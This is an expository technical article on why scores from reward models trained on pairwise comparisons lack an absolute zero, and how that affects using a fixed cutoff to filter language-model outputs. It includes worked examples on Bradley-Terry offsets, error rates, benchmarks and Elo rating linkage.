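# Setting an absolute cutoff on a learned score to filter unacceptable model outputs

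## What a score cutoff does and what can go wrong

A score cutoff is a rule that decides which outputs of a language model reach its users. For example, a bank might use a model to answer customers' questions. The model drafts an answer, and a second model, the scorer, takes the question and the draft and returns a single number, higher for better drafts. If the score is above a fixed value, the cutoff, the bank's software sends the draft to the customer. Otherwise it requests a new draft or declines to answer. In general, the system accepts an output y for a prompt x when r(x,y) > τ, where r(x,y) is the score and τ is the cutoff.

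Companies already sell such filters. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has one in its Bedrock service that scores each answer for grounding (whether the source documents support it) and for relevance. The customer sets a threshold for each score, and the service replaces any answer that scores below either one with a fixed message. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* sets both thresholds at 0.6 in its example and adds that a finance application may need a higher one, which will block more answers. Some of the blocked answers will be fine. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, in the stricter of the filter's two versions even a reasonable inference or a conversational phrase lowers the grounding score if the source document does not contain it, so a correct and friendly answer can score below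 0.6.

### Scorers that learn from single outputs, and scorers that learn from pairs

Some scorers learn from single outputs that somebody has marked acceptable or unacceptable. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common example, the outcome reward model, which learns from solutions that are each labelled correct or incorrect. It outputs a probability p that a solution is correct. Training penalises the model by −log p when the label is "correct" and by −log(1−p) when it is "incorrect", so a confident mistake receives a large penalty.

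A cutoff is easy to choose when the score is a probability. Let p be the probability that an answer is acceptable, and suppose that sending an unacceptable answer does harm c₁ and withholding an acceptable one does harm c₂. Sending then has an expected harm of (1−p)c₁ and withholding an expected harm of pc₂, so the filter should send the answer when p is at least c₁/(c₁+c₂). If sending a bad answer does nine times the harm of withholding a good one, the cutoff is 0.9. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) recommends training a language model filter's scorer only to estimate the probability and accounting for the harms in the decision rule, so that a change of policy does not require retraining. This advice holds only to the extent that the scorer is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are acceptable.

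Developers use scorers called reward models to train language models towards outputs people like. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a rater sees two outputs to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) popularised the method. In that paper, a person chose between short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned its reward from those choices.

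The usual terms for reward models obscure this difference because they describe a model's output rather than its training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls a model "pointwise" if it scores one response at a time and "pairwise" if it takes two and picks the better one. A typical reward model is pointwise in that sense, although all its training examples were comparisons, and its score alone doesn't show how it was trained. As Lambert points out, a model trained to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones is still learning from pairs, and its loss doesn't take into account that one solution was correct in itself.

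Even when the purpose is to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, people collect pairwise comparisons mostly because it is hard to grade single outputs consistently. A rater who gives marks out of five has to hold the same standard from the first item to the last, but it can be obvious which of two outputs is better without any standard. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes this argument for dialogue. The measured advantage for human raters is modest. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people who judged translations rated the ease of each task from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), and gave comparison 5.69 and five-point grading 4.8. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), raters of computer-generated gestures finished a page of comparisons about six seconds sooner than a page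 of ratings.

The gap looks wider when language models are the raters. *QuRating* (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge the writing style of documents and checked its judgements against those of humans on 45 pairs. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two orderings and equals 1 when they match, was 0.79 when the model compared documents and 0.61 when it graded them from 1 to 10. That test was small and used an old model, but Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the same pattern with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When GPT-5 graded each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the two answers directly, only 3.9% tied, and its agreement with the reference labels rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting each tie as half right.

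Easy pairs can make pairwise comparison look more reliable than it is, because raters agree on them more often. Eight raters in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) agreed with one another 95% of the time, but the two items in many of their pairs differed greatly in quality. Comparisons also leave out absolute quality, which a filter needs. When a rater of translations called a tie, the 2018 study had no way to record whether both were good or both were bad. One practitioner in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) made the same complaint about rankings in general, saying that outputs can be ranked even if they are all bad, and the ranking doesn't help in judging any of them.

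### The Bradley-Terry formula

Training on pairs needs a rule that turns scores into predictions about choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depend on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each one 50% of the time. If the scores differ by 2, the predicted chance that raters will choose the higher-scoring output is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%. A difference of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the rater made. At a difference of 2, the penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose the higher-scoring output and 2.13 if the rater chose the other one.

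Scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% chance that the first output is preferred, and so do scores of −7 and −9. The data determine only the difference between two outputs' scores, not where those scores fall on the scale, so no value of the score means "good enough". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that the absolute value of such a reward "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning".

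### Two kinds of error and the base rate

A cutoff on any learned score can let an unacceptable output through or block an acceptable one. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of unacceptable outputs that the filter lets through. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that it blocks. The base rate, b, is the share of outputs that are unacceptable before filtering.

Users see none of these directly. What matters to them is how much of what they receive is unacceptable, and that follows by counting. Out of N outputs, bN are unacceptable, and the filter accepts baN of those. The other (1−b)N are acceptable, and the filter accepts (1−b)(1−f)N of them. The share of unacceptable outputs among the accepted ones is therefore

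ba / (ba + (1−b)(1−f)).

Say the model drafts 100 answers, of which 20 are unacceptable (b = 0.2), and the filter has a = 0.1 and f = 0.2. It accepts 2 of the 20 bad answers and 64 of the 80 good ones. Customers get 66 answers, of which 2 (3%) are bad. The filter blocks the other 34, of which 16 (nearly half) are good.

With a worse model, a larger share of the answers the same filter accepts are bad. If half the drafts are unacceptable, the filter accepts 5 bad answers and 40 good ones, so the share rises to 11% even though a and f have not changed. The filter multiplies the odds that an output is bad by a/(1−f), here one eighth, whatever the odds were before filtering. A vendor can measure a and f on its own test data, but it cannot promise a customer any particular share of bad answers without knowing the customer's b. Even a and f may change if the customer's prompts are unlike the test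 prompts.

Raising τ can only lower a and raise f, or leave them unchanged, since every output that clears a higher cutoff also clears a lower one. Choosing τ therefore means trading one error against the other. The trade-off is better when the scores of acceptable and unacceptable outputs overlap less. If the filter accepts both groups at the same rate, so that a = 1−f, the formula returns b, and the filter has discarded outputs without any benefit.

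### A scorer can rank well and filter badly

That last case can arise even when the scorer gets every comparison right. For example, two prompts might each have one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, which the scorer gives 5 and 3 on the first prompt and 1 and −1 on the second. It orders both pairs correctly, each by a margin of 2. But accepting both good answers requires a cutoff below 1, which also lets through the bad answer that scored 3. Blocking that answer requires a cutoff of at least 3, which also blocks the good answer that scored 1.

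The problem gets worse with more prompts. Suppose each prompt has its own offset, which raises or lowers the scores of all its outputs equally, and the offsets are spread evenly from 0 to 40. Each prompt has a bad answer, whose score equals the offset, and a good answer, which scores 2 points higher, so the scorer is 100% accurate on pairs within a prompt. With a cutoff of 20, the filter still accepts 50% of the bad answers and 55% of the good ones. This means 48% of the accepted answers are bad, compared with 50% without a filter.

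Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that such an offset doesn't affect a comparison between two outputs to the same prompt, or best-of-N, in which the system draws several outputs to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It does change which outputs pass a single cutoff over all prompts. They also measured this effect in trained models, using answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They compared two versions of a small reward model that differed only in whether training included the average rating of each prompt's answers. The version trained without the averages was slightly better at ordering answers within a prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. But when each version kept the top 30% of all answers to 1,123 prompts, which amounts to one cutoff for the whole pool, the answers kept by the version trained without the averages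 had a mean rating of 3.23, against 3.35 for the version trained with them. A random choice would have averaged 2.85.

A second experiment included a Bradley-Terry model. It picked the best of four answers to a prompt about as well as the version with averages, and the difference of 0.016 points could easily be chance. Over the whole pool, it scored 0.18 points lower and improved on random selection by only a little over half as much. So real scorers are a good way from the worst case above. A network trained only on pairs still learned some information about which prompts had better answers, though its training did not require it to. A developer who tests only accuracy on pairs will not find out how much of this information a scorer has.

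Conversely, a score that is poor at ranking answers to the same prompt may still be useful for filtering. In Landesberg's main benchmark of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all answers, which many teams would accept. Within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing the top-graded of four answers achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. Most of the variation in the grades (74%) and in the labels (81%) was between prompts, so the overall correlation came largely from the grades being lower on prompts whose answers were all poor. That doesn't help in choosing among four answers to one prompt, but it could be quite useful for a filter, although Landesberg did not test the judge as one.

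Pairwise comparisons do not set a zero point for the score, so anyone who wants to put a cutoff on a scorer trained on them has to get one from another source. Choosing τ also requires labeled outputs, because a and f cannot be estimated without them. The chosen value may then stop being suitable when the prompts and answers change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff for each of six reward models so that it kept 30% of the answers in one half of their data. On the other half, the cutoffs kept between 26% and 35%. On a related dataset with different prompts and answers, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

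## Why scores learned from comparisons have no zero

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a rater's choice from the difference between two scores, so an amount that both scores share has no effect on the prediction. Let C(x) be any amount that depends on the prompt x but not on the output, and add it to every score. For two outputs to the same prompt,

(r(x,y₁) + C(x)) − (r(x,y₂) + C(x)) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

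Adding a constant C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x leaves every predicted probability unchanged. It also leaves the training loss unchanged, because the loss depends on the scores only through those probabilities. C(x) can be 5 for one prompt and −40 for the next. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues conclude in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that the reward is "unidentifiable from the data". More comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't help, because C(x) cancels in all of them.

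Wang and colleagues explain that the logistic function converts a score into the probability that the output is good if the scorer was trained on single labelled outputs, but not if it was trained on pairs. A score of 3 becomes 95%, but an equally accurate scorer with C(x) = −5 gives the same output a score of −2, which becomes 12%. They add that any non-linear transformation of the score depends on C(x). This includes a cutoff, which turns every score into either "accept" or "block".

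The offset does no harm in the main use of reward models, which is training a language model. The probabilities of all possible outputs to a prompt sum to one, so adding C(x) to every output's score raises the prompt's average score by C(x) whatever the language model does, and the best policy stays the same. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) uses this argument to show that the reward has one free constant per prompt in training too. A developer can therefore train a language model successfully with a reward model without knowing its offsets.

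### Which scores the comparisons tie together

In older uses of the Bradley-Terry model, such as ranking sports teams, comparisons determine the scores up to a single constant added to all of them. If A is 1 logit above B and B is 2 above C, then A is 3 above C, even if nobody compared A with C. The items form a graph, with a line between any two that somebody has compared. The graph is connected when a chain of lines leads from every item to every other, and fixing one score then fixes all the rest. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states this formally: on a connected graph, if a set of scores fits the choice probabilities exactly, the only other sets that do are those made by adding one constant to every score. If the graph is split into separate pieces, each piece has its own unknown constant, because raising every score in one piece by the same amount changes no prediction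 for a compared pair.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models gave the better reply, comes close to the ideal case. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. The one constant that remains undetermined is harmless, because if every score is 7 points too high, raising the cutoff by 7 points leaves every decision the same. A developer who chooses the cutoff from labelled outputs makes this correction automatically.

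In reward model training data, by contrast, raters compare two outputs to the same prompt, so no comparison connects outputs to different prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that N outputs typically come with only N/2 comparisons, because each output appears in a single pair. A dataset of 100,000 outputs then provides information on 50,000 differences and leaves 50,000 constants unknown, one for each pair. They contrast this with the theoretical minimum for estimating N separate scores, which is on the order of N log N comparisons. For a filter, the lack of connections between prompts is a bigger obstacle than the shortage of comparisons, and having more raters judge the same pairs would not remove it. Comparing outputs across prompts would, but it would give raters a harder question.

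### Two prompts and three scorers

Suppose prompts A and B each have one acceptable and one unacceptable output, and three scorers rate them as follows.

| Output | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, acceptable | 3 | 1 | −7 |
| A, unacceptable | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| B, acceptable | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B, unacceptable | −3 | −1 | −3 |

All three scorers put the acceptable output 2 points above the unacceptable one on both prompts. Each has 100% pairwise accuracy and a training loss of about 0.13 per pair.

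No single cutoff works for scorer 1, because A's unacceptable output scores higher than B's acceptable one. A cutoff of 0 accepts everything for prompt A and nothing for prompt B. Scorer 2 is scorer 1 with C(A) = −2 and C(B) = 2, and a cutoff of 0 separates its acceptable outputs from its unacceptable ones. Scorer 3 is scorer 1 with C(A) = −10 and C(B) = 0, and a cutoff of −5 accepts everything for B and nothing for A. Nothing in the comparisons makes training favor scorer 2 over the other two.

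### Where a neural scorer's offsets come from

A neural scorer computes every score from one set of parameters rather than storing a separate number for each output, so each prompt has a definite offset after training. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe the data as one Bradley-Terry model per prompt, which the network merges into a single function. The comparisons don't determine these offsets, so something else in training must.

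A very simple scorer might compute a weighted sum of features, some describing only the prompt (such as its length or whether it is about medicine) and some describing the output (such as whether it cites a source). The prompt features have the same value for both outputs in a pair, so they cancel in the difference, and the comparisons never change their weights. Those weights keep their random initial values, or shrink towards zero if the developer penalises large weights. Either way, they shift the scores of all outputs to a given prompt by the same amount, which does not depend on the raters' judgments.

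The last layer of a real reward model behaves similarly. Hong and colleagues describe the score as the product of a weight vector W, which starts out random, and a vector h(x,y) that the language model computes from the prompt and the output. Each pair changes W in proportion to h(x,y₁) − h(x,y₂), so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out of the update but still contributes to both scores. This common part is less isolated from training than in the simple scorer, because training also changes the layers that compute h.

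But shared parameters can also make the offsets informative. If raters usually prefer answers that cite a source, the scorer might learn to add 2 points for a source. When both answers to a new prompt cite one, both get the 2 points, and the prompt's offset is higher because both answers have a feature raters usually prefer. This is presumably why a scorer trained only on pairs can filter at all.

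Sun and colleagues prove that a network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate, if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the text's embedding (the vector that represents it). They describe this as learning the reward up to an additive constant. When both responses in every training pair answer the same prompt, r(x,y) + C(x) predicts the choices as well as r(x,y), and a network that reads the prompt can represent many different functions C. The constant can therefore still differ from prompt to prompt, which makes the guarantee weaker for a filter than it sounds.

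### How large the offsets are in practice

Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had them score the same outputs on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the median variance across the ten models, first for the preferred output's score and then for the difference between the preferred and rejected outputs' scores.

| Dataset | Score of preferred output | Difference within the pair |
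|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat, hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the models' scores had varied independently for each output, the variance of the difference between two scores would have been about twice that of a single score, or roughly 8 to 10. It was far smaller, so most of the variation between models shifted both scores in a pair together. On a typical reasoning prompt, the difference between the two answers' scores varied by about 0.1 points across models, while the scores themselves varied by about 2 points.

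Part of that disagreement is harmless, because each model may add its own constant to its scores on all prompts. If these constants were the only cause, the variance would be the same for every input, but Banerjee and colleagues found that it varied a good deal. Some of that variation comes from disagreement about individual outputs, so their figures show that score levels are much less stable than score differences but don't isolate the prompt offsets.

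Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came closer to measuring how much the offsets harm selection. They had six public reward models score 1,512 answers to 378 prompts and kept each model's top 30%. The kept answers had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, against 3.73 for the best possible selection of the same size. The researchers split this shortfall into two parts. Taking a better number of answers from each prompt, still in the model's own order, would have raised the mean by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. About nine-tenths of the shortfall therefore came from how the scores compared between prompts. No scorer could eliminate the whole shortfall, because only one person rated each answer and the best possible selection benefits from ratings that were too high by chance.

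The offsets still contained useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt, which removes differences in average score between prompts but preserves the ranking within each prompt. This replaced between 23% and 50% of the kept answers. The new answers had mean ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced, so the mean rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six models had learned from pairs alone, and two of those three had the largest drops. The result held on IFEval, a test of whether outputs follow checkable instructions, where the share of kept outputs that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The losses were smaller on news summaries, and one model had none.

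### What one point of score means

How much quality a point represents is also uncertain. A difference of 1 means that raters pick the higher-scoring output 73% of the time. That percentage depends on both how much better the output is and how reliably raters notice. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each rater perceives an output's true value with some random error. The log-odds of a choice then equal the true difference in value divided by the spread of the errors, and differences between learned scores estimate this ratio. If raters' errors are twice as large on legal questions as on spelling questions, the same difference in quality produces half the difference in score on legal questions.

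Xing makes a similar argument about attention. In his model the log-odds are βΔ, where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful rater would find and β measures how much of that difference raters notice. (He also allows for a bias towards one option, such as the one shown first.) Only the product βΔ can be estimated from the choices. A slightly worse answer and an answer with a serious but well-hidden mistake can therefore both score half a point below their rivals, though it is much more important to block the one with the mistake.

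To show how much β can vary, Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true difference. Each extra step of difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least consistent person and 2.70 for the most consistent, so at a difference of one step they chose correctly 61% and 94% of the time. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The experiment tested perception and compared people rather than kinds of prompt, so the sixfold range doesn't apply to preference data. But given how much consistency varied in this task, it would be surprising if raters were equally consistent on poems and on tax questions.

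Preference datasets provide even less information, because most pairs have only one label. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) notes that a binary choice conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength, so standard training has to infer strength by generalising from other comparisons. A single pair doesn't limit the difference between its two scores. The penalty for a correctly ordered pair is 0.13 at a score difference of 2 and 0.02 at 4, and it keeps falling as the difference grows, so the scores move apart until the training run ends or another pair or penalty holds them back.

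If each prompt's scores were measured from the true boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, a cutoff of 0 would work at any scale, because multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. A cutoff set above 0 as a safety margin would still depend on the scale. For example, suppose two outputs are both a distance of 1 above the boundary, one on a prompt with β = 2 and the other on a prompt with β = 0.5. Their scores are 2 and 0.5, so a cutoff of 1 accepts the first and blocks the second.

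When β varies between pairs of outputs to the same prompt, even the ranking can be wrong. Xing gives an example with outputs A, B and C whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Raters favour the better output in every pair, but the log-odds for B over C are five times those for A over B and for A over C. If the log-odds are small and each pair is equally common, the fitted scores are in the ratio 8 to 10 to 0, which puts B above A. This kind of variation can be detected because, if β were constant, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to those for A over C. Xing checked 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes and found more inconsistency than chance would explain (p = 0.008), although the best set of scores lost only about 0.003 bits per vote. The check can't be run on a preference dataset with one pair per prompt, because it needs at least three outputs to the same prompt.

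### Subtracting an average

Developers have long known that the overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, and they usually correct for it by subtracting a mean. In its 2020 work on summarisation, OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and it did the same for InstructGPT in 2022 using answers written by labellers. This method subtracts the same number from every score. It changes nothing in the example above, because scorer 1's four scores already average 0, and so do scorer 2's. Both projects used their scores to train a language model, where the offsets cancel anyway.

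Hong and colleagues build the centring into training. For a batch B of comparisons, they add a penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, equal to the squared mean of all the scores in the batch:

( (1/(2|B|)) Σᵢ [r(xᵢ,y_w) + r(xᵢ,y_l)] )²

Here y_w is the output the rater chose for prompt xᵢ and y_l is the one the rater rejected. The penalty is meant to keep scores from becoming extreme, which the paper links to poor accuracy on new prompts and outputs, and the paper reports an improvement of more than 5% on difficult comparisons. The penalty was not designed for filtering. If a batch consists of prompts A and B, the penalty is zero for scorer 1, because A's high scores and B's low scores offset each other. The penalty imposes only one condition per batch, but each prompt in the batch has its own unknown constant.

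Because training shuffles the batches, the penalty has some effect on single prompts over many batches. If the prompts' average scores have mean m and variance v, the expected penalty for a randomly drawn batch is m² + v/|B|. The penalty therefore discourages differences between prompts, but less as the batch grows. The paper also states a gradient proportional to each output's own score, but that is the gradient of a different penalty, on the squares of the individual scores, which would pull each prompt's pair of scores towards 0 directly.

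Even a pull strong enough to make the two scores for every prompt average 0 would only place the zero halfway between the two outputs, whatever their quality. That is the right place for prompts A and B, which have one acceptable output each. But on a prompt with two acceptable outputs, a cutoff of 0 blocks one of them, and on a prompt with two unacceptable outputs, it lets one through. The same objection applies to another loss that Hong and colleagues test, which pushes the chosen output's score above 0 and the rejected output's score below 0. The rater chose that output because it was better than the alternative, which may have been terrible. Telling these cases apart requires a different kind of information, such as an accept-or-reject judgement or a reference response of known quality.

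### Why ranking benchmarks miss the problem

The standard tests of reward models compare scores within a prompt, so scorers 1, 2 and 3 get identical results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used example. In five of its six parts, the reward model scores four outputs to a prompt and gets a point if the one correct output scores highest. Adding 100 to all four scores doesn't change which output scores highest.

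Malik and colleagues checked the benchmark against practical use by having 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 outputs on a range of tasks. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its success at picking was 0.87. This is good evidence that the benchmark predicts how well a model chooses among outputs to one prompt, but it isn't evidence about cutoffs, because picking the best of 16 is also unaffected by C(x).

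The sixth part, Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers each, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and the margin between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. For example, correct answers at 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2 have a spread of 0.8, and if the highest-scoring incorrect answer is at 2.0, the margin is 2.2 and the model passes. It would also pass if 100 were added to every score, or if every score were multiplied by ten, so Ties doesn't test the level of the scores. It does measure whether a prompt has a clear gap in which a filter's cutoff could go, but not whether the gaps for different prompts overlap.

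A test for filtering has to pool outputs to many prompts and compare their scores with labels of absolute quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared two ways of choosing among nine scorers. Choosing by the quality of the pooled selection, rather than by accuracy within prompts, improved the selection on new prompts by 0.04 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The gain disappeared when they left out 57 prompts whose four answers had all received the same rating. A ranking test cannot use such prompts because no answer is better than the others, but a filter still has to accept or block all four.

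## When ratings from different pools can be compared

Elo ratings, which chess federations use for players and leaderboards use for language models, are Bradley-Terry scores in smaller units. Suppose items A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. The Elo formula uses powers of 10^(1/400) where the Bradley-Terry formula uses powers of e, so the two differ only in their unit, and 1 logit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) converts a model's Bradley-Terry score θ into the rating 1500 + (400/ln 10)θ, where the 1500 is only a convention.

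Elo ratings change after every comparison. The new rating of A is

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A),

where S_A is the actual result and K is the step size. With K = 32, the winner between two equally rated items gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. An item rated 400 points above its opponent gains only 3 points for a win and loses 29 for a defeat. The term S_A − E_A is also the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood for that comparison, so Elo updating amounts to fitting the Bradley-Terry model one comparison at a time, with steps that never shrink. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses all the comparisons at once, so their order cannot affect it.

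### Order and step size

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how much the order of comparisons affects Elo ratings of language models, whose quality stays fixed. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, started both at 1400, and recomputed the ratings after shuffling the same results into up to 10,000 orders. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, its rating was stable. When the win rate was close to 50%, the two ratings often crossed within a single sequence, and larger values of K made this worse. Averaging over about 100 orders was enough to stabilize the ratings.

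The update rule explains these results. For two nearly equal items, each comparison adds random noise to the gap between their ratings and also pulls the gap back towards its true value. The two effects balance when the gap has a variance of about 174K, or a standard deviation of 13 points at K = 1, 53 at K = 16 and 75 at K = 32. A 51% win rate corresponds to a true gap of only 7 points, which is smaller than all three standard deviations, while a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 70 points.

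A small K reduces the noise, but the ratings take longer to reach the values that fit the results. In another simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, model A beat model B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. Ratings that average 1400 and fit these win rates are about 1468 for A, 1461 for B and 1270 for C. With K = 16 and 100 match orders, they obtained 1460, 1453 and 1287. With K = 1, they obtained 1434, 1454 and 1312, which puts B above A. A single scale fits these win rates exactly, so the reversal comes from ratings that had not yet moved far enough. Boubdir and colleagues instead present it as a failure of transitivity, the property that A should rank above C if A beats B and B beats C.

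Votes from Chatbot Arena showed the same pattern. Claude-1 beat Claude-2.1 in 59% of their comparisons, and its lead held at every K and number of orders tested. Votes between two versions of GPT-4 split 51% to 49%, and their rating difference was volatile with a single order. The paper recommends averaging over at least 100 orders and using a small K when items are close.

Sequential rating updates are usually unnecessary for a filter, because a finished output doesn't improve between comparisons as a chess player might. With sequential updates, an output near the cutoff could pass or fail depending on which of its comparisons came last. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) simulated comparisons of texts with known quality and found that Bradley-Terry scores outperformed sequentially updated Elo ratings on every dataset.

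### What a rating of 1200 means

In Elo updating with a constant K, the winner gains what the loser loses, so the average rating in a pool stays at its starting value however good or bad the items are. Suppose a developer rates 500 drafts by a weak model in one pool and 500 drafts by a strong model in another, and starts every draft at 1400. Both pools still average 1400 at the end. In either pool, a draft rated 1200 has an expected score of 0.24 against an average draft, so it loses about three times in four. That draft might be an answer with serious factual errors in the weak model's pool and a correct answer with a clumsy opening in the strong model's pool, but a cutoff of 1200 would treat both the same way.

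The same thing happens in search, where each pool is the set of documents found for one query. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each query and warns that the top document for one query may be very useful, while the top document for another is "merely the best of weak alternatives". The benchmark rescales each query's scores to run from 0 to 5. This limits any one query's influence on the final result, but the best document gets a 5 even if it is useless.

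A rating also depends on who makes the comparisons. Kargi and Salinas note that on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers, Gemini-2.5 had a reported win rate of 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another. These rates put it 230 Elo points above its opponent with the first judge and 6 points below with the second. Two sets of ratings of the same items therefore need to be linked before they can be compared if different raters produced them.

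### How the choice of pairs changes the score

Developers often build preference data by drawing N answers to a prompt from a language model, taking the best as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry scorer learns from such pairs. The cleanest case is one in which the rejected answer is a separate random draw from the same model. With unlimited data, the learned score is then

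r(x,y) = log( P_best(y|x) / P_base(y|x) ) + C(x),

where P_base is the probability that the model produces y in a single draw and P_best is the probability that y is the best of N draws. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. If each individual answer is rare, the ratio is close to N·F(y)^(N−1), so the difference between the scores of two answers is about

(N − 1) · log( F(y₁) / F(y₂) ).

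This formula depends only on where the answers rank among the model's other answers, not on how good they are in themselves. Suppose 90% of a weak model's answers are no better than y₁, and 80% are no better than y₂. For a stronger model, those figures might be 50% and 20%. The score differences, in logits, are as follows.

| Source of the pairs | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
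| Strong model | 0.92 | 2.7 | 13.7 |

The scores of the same two answers change with the model and with N, but their ranking never does. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this ranking always matches the true one in this setting. In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same N draws as the chosen one, so the formula is only an approximation, which improves as N grows. The theory also assumes that whoever picks the best answer makes no mistakes. The paper's experiments measured how often trained scorers ordered pairs correctly, so they support its advice on ranking more directly than these score differences.

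The advice on ranking is to use a larger N when labels are scarce. On one dataset, a scorer trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. However, two scorers can produce identical rankings and still need different cutoffs, so a developer who increases N and keeps the old cutoff may find that the filter accepts a very different set of outputs.

### Linking two pools

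Suppose a developer has a cutoff of 1200 that works in pool A and now has a new batch of outputs, pool B, with ratings from its own comparisons. Nobody has compared an item in A with an item in B, so the offset between the two scales is unknown. Estimating that offset is called linking, and the developer can do it by putting some items in both pools or by comparing items across pools.

When two pools have rated some of the same outputs, the developer can estimate the offset between their scales by averaging the differences between those outputs' ratings. If three outputs have ratings of 1150, 1230 and 1290 in pool A and 1320, 1410 and 1450 in pool B, their B ratings are higher by 170, 180 and 160 points, or 170 on average. A cutoff of 1200 in pool A therefore becomes 1370 in pool B. The three differences are close to each other, which is reassuring. If one of them had been 400, the developer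 would want to find out whether raters had seen a different version of that output or followed different instructions.

Cross-pool comparisons take one more step. The developer pairs items with equal nominal ratings, such as a 1250 from A with a 1250 from B, and asks raters which is better. If the two scales were aligned, each pool would win about half the time. Suppose that the items from A win 73 of 100 comparisons. The estimated offset is

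log(73/27) ≈ 0.99 logits,

and its standard error is

1 / √(100 × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 0.225 logits.

In Elo points, the offset is about 173 with a standard error of 39. An item from B is therefore about 173 points worse than an item from A with the same rating, and the cutoff of 1200 becomes 1373 in pool B. The 95% interval for the new cutoff runs from about 1296 to 1450, and a large share of pool B could fall in that range. Halving the standard error takes 400 comparisons.

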